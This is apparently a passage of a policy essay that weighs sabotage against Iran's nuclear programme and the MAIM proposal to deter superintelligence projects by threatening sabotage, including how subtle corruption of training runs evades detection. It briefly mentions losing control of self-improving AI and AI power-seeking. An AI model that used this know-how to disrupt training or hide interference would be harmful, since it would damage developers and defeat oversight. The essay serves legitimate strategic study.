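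Barak has said that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu planned attacks in 2010, 2011 and 2012, but had to call them off each time. The best-documented obstacles had little to do with sabotage. In November 2010, the chief of staff of Israel's armed forces, Gabi Ashkenazi, refused to approve the plan because Israel wasn't yet capable of carrying it out. The United States withheld the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that would have made a strike easier. It also sent senior officials to Israel so often that an attack would probably have embarrassed or endangered one of them.

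The New York Times reported in January 2012, in an article reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment, that the accelerating covert campaign appeared intended to make the debate over a strike irrelevant. This is good evidence of what officials hoped to achieve. Sabotage probably helped the opponents of a strike, especially in 2011, but Israel might well have held back without it.

### Delay without negotiation

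Sabotage may also have made it easier to postpone a settlement, because a government that believes it has gained three years may feel less need to make an unpopular concession. The outline of the 2015 nuclear deal, which let Iran keep some enrichment under strict limits, was visible by 2006. The United States didn't make a serious offer along those lines until 2013, and Iran installed thousands of centrifuges in the meantime.

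This criticism is only partly convincing for those years. Barack Obama began his presidency with an offer of talks without preconditions, and the commentary in The Washington Post described "near-constant" American proposals for dialogue. Iran rejected several of them. An earlier American concession might have failed because sanctions had not yet given Iran enough reason to accept it.

The criticism fits 2020 much better. The explosion that destroyed the centrifuge workshop at Natanz that July may have delayed Iran's work by months, but nobody was using the time to negotiate. Donald Trump had said in January that he "couldn't care less" whether Iran negotiated, and Rouhani refused to talk while American sanctions remained. A defender could reply that the delay preserved time for the next American president, who did reopen talks. But by then the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh had helped get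 a law through Iran's parliament that required more enrichment and less inspection.

### The talks of 2021

In 2021 Joe Biden's government tried to restore the nuclear agreement through talks in Vienna. Iranian officials wouldn't meet the Americans, so other governments carried messages between them. Law in Action recounts that Iran announced its latest centrifuges on 10 April, and that a blackout damaged machines at Natanz within hours. Mohammad Javad Zarif, the foreign minister, claimed the attack had strengthened Iran's hand.

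He was right in a limited sense, because Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which gave it something new to trade. But Iran didn't get any agreement. The talks continued for several more rounds, and by June the two sides had settled most of the technical questions. The main remaining problem was Iran's demand for a guarantee that no future American president would leave the agreement as Trump had. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

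The sabotage therefore neither ended the talks nor made Iran noticeably more flexible. One reason is that Iran now expected such attacks. Vićić and colleagues model hidden sabotage as adding to the pressure of sanctions by making a government doubt its own programme. The blackout was unlikely to have that effect because Iran immediately blamed it on Israel.

Iran also had no clear way to make the attacks stop. Before 2015 the United States took part in the sabotage, led the negotiations and restrained Israel, so a bargain with Washington had a good chance of ending most of the pressure. In 2021 the presumed attacker was Israel, which opposed the agreement Biden wanted to restore, so Iran could have accepted every American demand and still lost its centrifuges. Colin Kahl, who had advised Obama's government on Iran, thought Iranians assumed any Israeli attack had American permission. If they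 still assumed this in 2021, the blackout would have looked to them like more evidence that American promises were worthless.

The talks broke off that June, and a more conservative president took office in Iran in August. Later efforts to revive the agreement also struggled. Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, listed covert action among the alternatives but warned that all of them had substantial downsides and "unreliable returns".

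### Did sabotage prevent the later wars or help to cause them?

Sabotage didn't prevent war permanently, since Israel attacked Iran openly in June 2025 and again, with the United States, in February 2026. Its defenders can still argue that it helped postpone the first war by more than a decade. Israeli leaders had wanted to bomb Iran since at least 2010, and covert attacks gave them a less dangerous option. Rovner and colleagues suggest that sabotage can sometimes relieve political tension. This may have happened in 2020 and 2021, when Israel reportedly struck Natanz twice and neither country went to war.

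This argument is persuasive only if there is reason to think that Israel would otherwise have attacked. In 2010 Israel lacked the means, in 2012 its generals and the United States opposed an attack, and from 2015 to 2018 the nuclear agreement was in force. Sabotage may have mattered most after 2018, when the agreement no longer restrained Iran and the American government was less likely to restrain Israel. But even then, Israel had to fear that Iran would retaliate with missiles and through its allies.

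Critics, however, can argue that sabotage in 2021 prompted Iran to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, which brought it close to a weapon and so made it a target. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) supports the last step. It finds that Iran at first used its ability to build a bomb quickly as a deterrent, apparently with some success against American pressure. During 2024 its conventional forces and allies proved weaker than expected, and its leaders came to see the programme as a vulnerability. They quietly moved closer to a weapon instead of rushing to build one, and the programme "invited, rather than deterred" attack.

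The earlier steps are less certain, because Iran was already exceeding the limits of the 2015 agreement and might have enriched uranium to 60 per cent anyway once the talks failed. The American withdrawal in 2018 was a more important cause than any act of sabotage, because it removed the limits Iran had been observing and made later promises hard to believe.

The delay also gave Iran's enemies time to prepare for a military attack, which sabotage had seemed to make unnecessary. In January 2012 Pentagon officials said they were improving their largest bunker-busting bomb so that it would work better against Fordow, Iran's deepest plant. The United States used this type of bomb there in 2025. Iran had less enriched uranium and less knowledge in 2012 than in 2025, but an attack in 2012 would have been less able to reach Fordow.

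Sabotage contributed most clearly to the war of 2025 through the exploding pagers of September 2024, which disrupted Hezbollah's communications. Rovner and colleagues write that this helped Israel's subsequent invasion of Lebanon. Iran had long tried to deter an attack on its nuclear sites by threatening retaliation through allied groups such as Hezbollah, so weakening Hezbollah also weakened one of Iran's main defences. This fits the finding by Rovner and colleagues that sabotage seldom achieves much alone but can help other policies succeed. Those policies can include war as well as negotiation.

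Sabotage may have made an Israeli attack somewhat less likely around 2011, and it probably made the 2025 crisis somewhat worse. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the timing of the war.

The war of 2026 is even harder to blame on a shortage of time. The previous June, Iran had lost nearly all its capacity to enrich uranium, though perhaps not its existing stock. Negotiations were also under way. According to the Spanish newspaper Segre's *Una operación que torpedea las negociaciones nucleares* (2026), the attack came about 48 hours after a third round of talks in Geneva and days before a technical meeting due in Vienna. Iran's foreign minister had just said that the two sides' positions were closer. The United States still demanded that Iran give up enrichment and limit the range of its missiles, while Iran offered only to reduce its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

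## Sabotage of artificial intelligence projects

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to restrain the development of artificial intelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, before it succeeded, and that if every government expected this, none would dare to try. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

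Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon, although the name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The Iranian record is therefore a fair test of the idea, at least where AI projects resemble nuclear ones.

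### What MAIM proposes

According to the argument, a government that alone had superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including some that would protect it from nuclear retaliation. A promise to use the system peacefully wouldn't reassure its rivals. If the government lost control of the system, every other country would be in danger, including its allies. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project whether or not they expected it to work as intended.

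Hendrycks and Khoja think that rivals could sabotage artificial intelligence projects. Developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies' security is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile enough, they say, for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

The threatened attacks would escalate from small, covert attacks on a project to large, open ones, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the development of advanced AI. The most severe include missile strikes on data centres and attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with small attacks gives the target a chance to back down.

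For the arrangement to be stable, governments would have to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and accept some inspection. They would also have to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would last for some years, until states could agree on one they could verify better.

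Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it's unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both a prediction that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects and a recommendation that they agree on rules to make this less dangerous. One can accept the prediction and still doubt that the rules would work.

### How far ahead could one state get?

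MAIM depends on the fear that a rival will get so far ahead that nobody can resist it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that no particular level of AI would automatically give the United States supremacy over China. The size of the gap between the two countries' systems matters more. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would have much less reason to risk a war.

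Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in AI between 2022 and 2025, and doubt that either country will suddenly leap ahead. Even if one did, the other might steal its model and could still protect enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites the argument behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as an example of technologists' hype about military AI.

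Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". If research then went ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of work at the old pace. The worry is reasonable, but it assumes that the leader keeps control of systems that are redesigning themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that such rapid development would make everyone, including the apparent winner, more likely to lose control.

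In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps rather than one leap, and much faster in some fields than others. New drugs and weapons would still need to be tested and manufactured. If he is right, no single moment would justify an attack. But he accepts that leaders who wrongly believed in a sudden leap might attack anyway.

Recent scores show that the leading AI companies are close together. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, ranked models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI joint first, with 53 points each, on 7 September 2026. By the end of the month a newer Anthropic model had reached 58, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best model. Index points don't convert neatly into months, but the tie between Anthropic and OpenAI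 suggests that sabotaging one American company would do little to slow the United States as a whole, because another could take its place.

### Seeing the danger in time

Inspectors at Natanz could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but AI progress has no such simple measure. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) writes that foreign intelligence services can track chips, data centres and computing power and still miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than leading American models.

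Arnold worries that a government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack, or that it might overlook a real bid until it was too late. Trying harder to avoid one of these errors makes the other more likely.

Even a fairly accurate intelligence service could easily raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that one in 20 large projects is a bid for superintelligence, and that the service identifies 80 per cent of these bids but also raises the alarm over 10 per cent of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would detect 40 of the 50 real bids and wrongly suspect 95 others, so about seven in ten of its alarms would be false.

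Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites. Spying could also raise tension, because an agent with enough access to judge a rival's progress could probably steal its secrets too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspection. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to attack dangerous projects if it needs inspections to find out which ones are dangerous.

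The Iranian case strengthens MIRI's objection. Iran agreed to much closer inspection in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but after the bombing of 2025 it cited the threat of attack as a reason to keep inspectors out. A government that expects sabotage has a good reason not to tell a potential attacker where its most important equipment is. Persuading a government to accept inspection probably takes a promise of safety or some other reward as well as a threat.

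### Where to draw the red line

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line, the point at which a project would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it where a huge fleet of AI systems is developing the next generation of AI entirely on its own. They think getting from there to superintelligence would take months or years, which would leave time to intervene.

MIRI thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could draw the line. A developer could also approach the line gradually, handing slightly more of the research to AI each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war. This already seems to be happening. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and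 a foreign government would have even less reliable information.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments could explain their positions in continuing talks, and if talks failed, a small attack would show that the other side had gone too far.

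The comparison with the power grid is only partly apt. Everybody would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With AI research, a government might not know whether its rival had crossed the line, and the rival might honestly believe that it hadn't.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to develop the most advanced models. These activities would be easier to monitor, just as an enrichment plant is easier to monitor than a weapon design. But drawing the line there would also mean threatening many projects with ordinary commercial purposes and giving up some of the benefits of better AI. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people now see training a large model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. A red line that covered ordinary large data centres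 would be clearer, but governments might be unwilling to enforce it.

### Would sabotage cause enough delay?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined developer. Companies watch a model's performance closely during training and could restore an earlier copy if something went wrong. An attack on the hardware would probably miss much of it, because different organisations run different equipment in many places. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

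In tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects. According to MIRI, the attacks slowed both sides but never halted either. This is weak evidence, since the people who designed and played these games had to guess how well sabotage would work. But it is consistent with the nuclear record, in which damage usually delayed a programme and seldom ended it.

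Delay alone may not deter anyone. If a government thought superintelligence would be worth 100 times what the project costs, and considered nothing else, it would go ahead unless sabotage had at least a 99 per cent chance of making the project fail. In a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that giving up a project leaves a government about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well try.

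Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the rival persists. The rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protection. It might also choose safer methods if its opponents made clear that they would attack an intelligence recursion but tolerate other work. A government that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions, which could help others justify stronger action.

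The last of these benefits is doubtful. Iran expanded its programme under sabotage, but that didn't show it had decided to build a bomb. A government might protect its data centres because it wants to dominate the world, or because somebody has threatened to attack them.

Delay could matter more in an AI race than it did in Iran because it can change who finishes first. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, its rival catches up. But if the leader retaliates and delays its rival by six months too, it regains its lead, and both finish six months later than they would have. Mutual sabotage could therefore slow AI development without either side gaining on the other.

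#### What six months is worth

AI has been improving so quickly that a few months make a considerable difference. METR, an American group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

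| Doubling time | Doublings lost in six months | How much longer the tasks would otherwise have been |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 2.1 | About 4 times |
| Four months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Seven months | About 0.9 | 1.8 times |

At a four-month doubling time, a developer's systems would go from handling ten-hour tasks to handling 28-hour tasks in six months. Sabotage that disabled its computers for those six months would prevent all of that progress only if its other work stopped too. Its researchers could keep improving their methods and studying what other companies published. Once the computers were working again, the researchers could train a better model than the one they had lost, so the net delay might be much shorter than the repair time.

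### Bottlenecks in AI and nuclear programmes

The effect of an attack also depends on whether the target can keep copies of what the attack destroys. Germany could replace the heavy water it lost at Vemork only by making more. Training an AI model produces weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Weights are stored as computer files, so a developer can keep copies in several countries.

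| What the project needs | Can outsiders see it? | Effect of destroying it | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Partly, by following sales and factories | The developer has to buy more from a few suppliers | Centrifuges |
| Power and buildings | Usually, because large sites are hard to hide | Months of repair, unless the work can move elsewhere | An enrichment hall |
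| Model weights | No | Little, if sound copies survive | Enriched uranium, but nobody can copy that |
| Training methods | No | Little, because many people may know them | Weapon designs |

Chips look like the most promising target for a long delay, because they are scarce and only a few companies can make the best ones. But a developer's existing chips would still work if the supply were cut off, so this would delay the next data centre more than the current model. Countries around the world buy from the same few factories, so an attack on one could also seriously harm the attacker and its allies.

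Copying weights protects them from destruction but makes them easier to steal. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, argues that theft could count as a MAIM attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft could make one side less afraid of the other without slowing either one down. It would also leave two governments with the dangerous system instead of one, which is worse if the main fear is losing control of it.

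Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the physical bottleneck may not last. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power needed for a given model, and better methods for training across several sites may eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. Attacks on large sites can delay the most advanced models but do little to stop these improvements. Centrifuge plants don't become unnecessary in this way, because the physics of separating uranium doesn't change.

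### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of sabotage inside an AI company involved an intern, not a foreign government. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed him in 2024 and said he had maliciously interfered with the training of models for a research project. Rumours spread online that he had disrupted work on more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures greatly exaggerated and said its commercial models weren't affected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

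ByteDance doesn't seem to have published how much time the project lost. It had an obvious interest in playing down the harm to its business, but the rumours are no more reliable than its account. The case mainly confirms that an insider can disrupt training without the resources of an intelligence service.

How long sabotage delays an AI project depends heavily on how soon the developer notices it. If the developer saves a copy of its model every day and discovers the damage at once, it loses a day's training plus the time it needs to find the cause. If the damage goes unnoticed for a month, the developer may have to repeat that month's training. MIRI is probably right that careful monitoring would expose crude interference, but fast16 showed that false results can be harder to detect than broken machines. A developer might also attribute the effects of subtle sabotage to a bad research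 idea and abandon a method that worked.

MAIM would make that mistake less likely, because a developer that expects sabotage is slower to blame its own methods. But such a developer might waste time looking for saboteurs who don't exist.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war with Iran provided the first real evidence of how long attacks can put data centres out of action. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

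AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate power and buildings, so that customers can keep operating if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates.

| Date in 2026 | State of the data centres |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Two zones fail in the Emirates and one in Bahrain |
| 3 March | Repairs are making progress in the Emirates, but AWS expects a long recovery |
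| 30 April | Amazon expects restoration to take several more months |
| 15 September | AWS says it can't restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones; the Bahrain region is effectively offline |

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the company's first warning. In April, Amazon forecast that restoring its damaged cloud operations would take months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September, it announced that it was unable to restore data centers hit by Iranian strikes; Haranas reports that the damage in Bahrain extended to several zones (*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). By then the gross delay had passed six months, and some of the data was permanently lost.

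The net effect on AWS's customers was smaller, at least for those who could move. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, unlike earlier software failures that had affected users worldwide. AWS advised customers to switch to another of its 39 regions. Local banks, payment firms and the delivery company Careem still had trouble, and customers lost any data they had stored only in an affected zone.

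These were cloud data centres, and nobody has reported that the strikes delayed an advanced AI model. A developer that lost its main training site might find it much harder than a bank would to move its work elsewhere, because few other sites have enough suitable chips to spare. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that AI sites are larger and easier to hit than the ones Iran struck. However, Haranas reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A company with that much money can replace three buildings, but it might not be able to replace the chips in a very large one quickly.

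The strikes are also a poor guide to covert sabotage. Iran admitted responsibility and said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS handled work for the American armed forces there, which AWS declined to discuss. The continuing war may explain part of the long outage, since a company has little reason to hurry repairs that another drone could undo. As at Natanz after the bombing, how long a site stays out of action depends on the threat of another attack as well as on the damage.

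### The danger of escalation

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of retaliation might prevent MAIM attacks altogether. In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh the danger of American superintelligence against that of nuclear war, and might prefer to wait. If the United States expected them to wait, their threat of sabotage wouldn't deter it.

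Another problem, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They add that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The number of targets matters most if a government has to destroy the whole industry. Attacking only the project about to succeed would be more feasible, provided that the attacker knew which one it was.

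Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race. They argue that a government that feared domination might go straight to war if there were no agreed series of escalating lesser attacks. They are right that a world without MAIM wouldn't necessarily be calm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also think a race would raise the danger of nuclear war, but say they can't determine whether deterrence or racing would raise it more.

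Secrecy can conflict with the messages that sabotage is supposed to send. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM doesn't require anybody to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter. But they also want early attacks to communicate a government's growing alarm. If the developer mistakes an attack for a software fault, or blames the wrong country, it won't recognise that government's alarm. The government could solve this by admitting responsibility in private, but it would then lose some of the protection from retaliation that secrecy offers.

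Public anger is difficult to predict, since nobody seems to have published a survey of how Americans or Chinese would react if a foreign power sabotaged their country's AI projects. Shandler, Gross and Canetti's group found in experiments on cyberattacks that support for retaliation depended on how lethal the attack was, which suggests that corrupting a training run would cause less anger than bombing a building full of workers. Putting data centres in remote places, as MAIM's supporters recommend, would reduce the deaths. But an attack can still affect many people far from the site if the same machines also run ordinary services, as the trouble at Gulf banks shows.

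Politicians would also have to explain any concession made under threat. Wildeford and Delaney think that opponents could portray an American agreement with China to slow down as giving in to blackmail, even if it was a good bargain. Fear of war could instead lead voters to accept a bad agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect public attitudes to change as people come to understand superintelligence, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments that relied on MAIM before any such change could find that neither their citizens nor their allies would support an attack.

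### Hidden and fortified projects

A developer that expects sabotage has good reason to spread its work over more sites, conceal its progress and keep outsiders away. Arnold expects rivals to adopt extreme secrecy and perhaps to publish false information to look less advanced than they are. This would resemble Iraq's move to a secret programme after the Osirak raid, and would make rivals' progress even harder to observe.

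Some American researchers recommend much of this protection. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry, and having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's projects. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the industry more resilient. Mazarr argues that MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. He thinks neither side would have much reason to attack an AI industry it could not destroy.

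This is persuasive for a government that mainly fears losing its own industry. It is less persuasive for one that fears its rival will succeed or lose control of its system. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would "invite panic". They would prefer AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, but it would be hard to persuade companies to leave themselves open to foreign spies. The same weaknesses would help thieves and terrorists, so companies need good security whatever they think of MAIM.

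Burying AI projects would be harder than burying centrifuges. A large data centre needs enormous amounts of electricity and has to get rid of the heat, and both are difficult to conceal. Companies that built underground would also lose time to competitors who kept building above ground. Even so, Hindustan Times reports that officials in the Emirates raised the idea of underground data centres after strikes by a few Iranian drones.

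Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried about improvements in ordinary security. Companies may use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and governments may guard the most important sites and vet the staff. Covert sabotage and cyberattacks could then become nearly impossible. A government that still wanted to stop its rival would have only missiles left, and might fire them at the wrong data centre because the rival had hidden the right one.

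Good security would remove the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, which are supposed to give both sides time to reconsider. This may already be happening to a small extent, because companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their models from theft. The top rung, physical attack, would remain, because protecting a building from a missile is much harder than protecting a computer from an intruder. Iran's opponents also moved from covert sabotage to open bombing, although better security doesn't seem to have been the reason.

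Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence may be worth considering if a catastrophe seems close, because a delay would give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI and governments time to negotiate. But governments locked in mutual sabotage might also train AI systems to watch and outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes such systems dangerous. Whether the extra time made AI safer would depend on how much of it went into research on control rather than into competing with rival governments.
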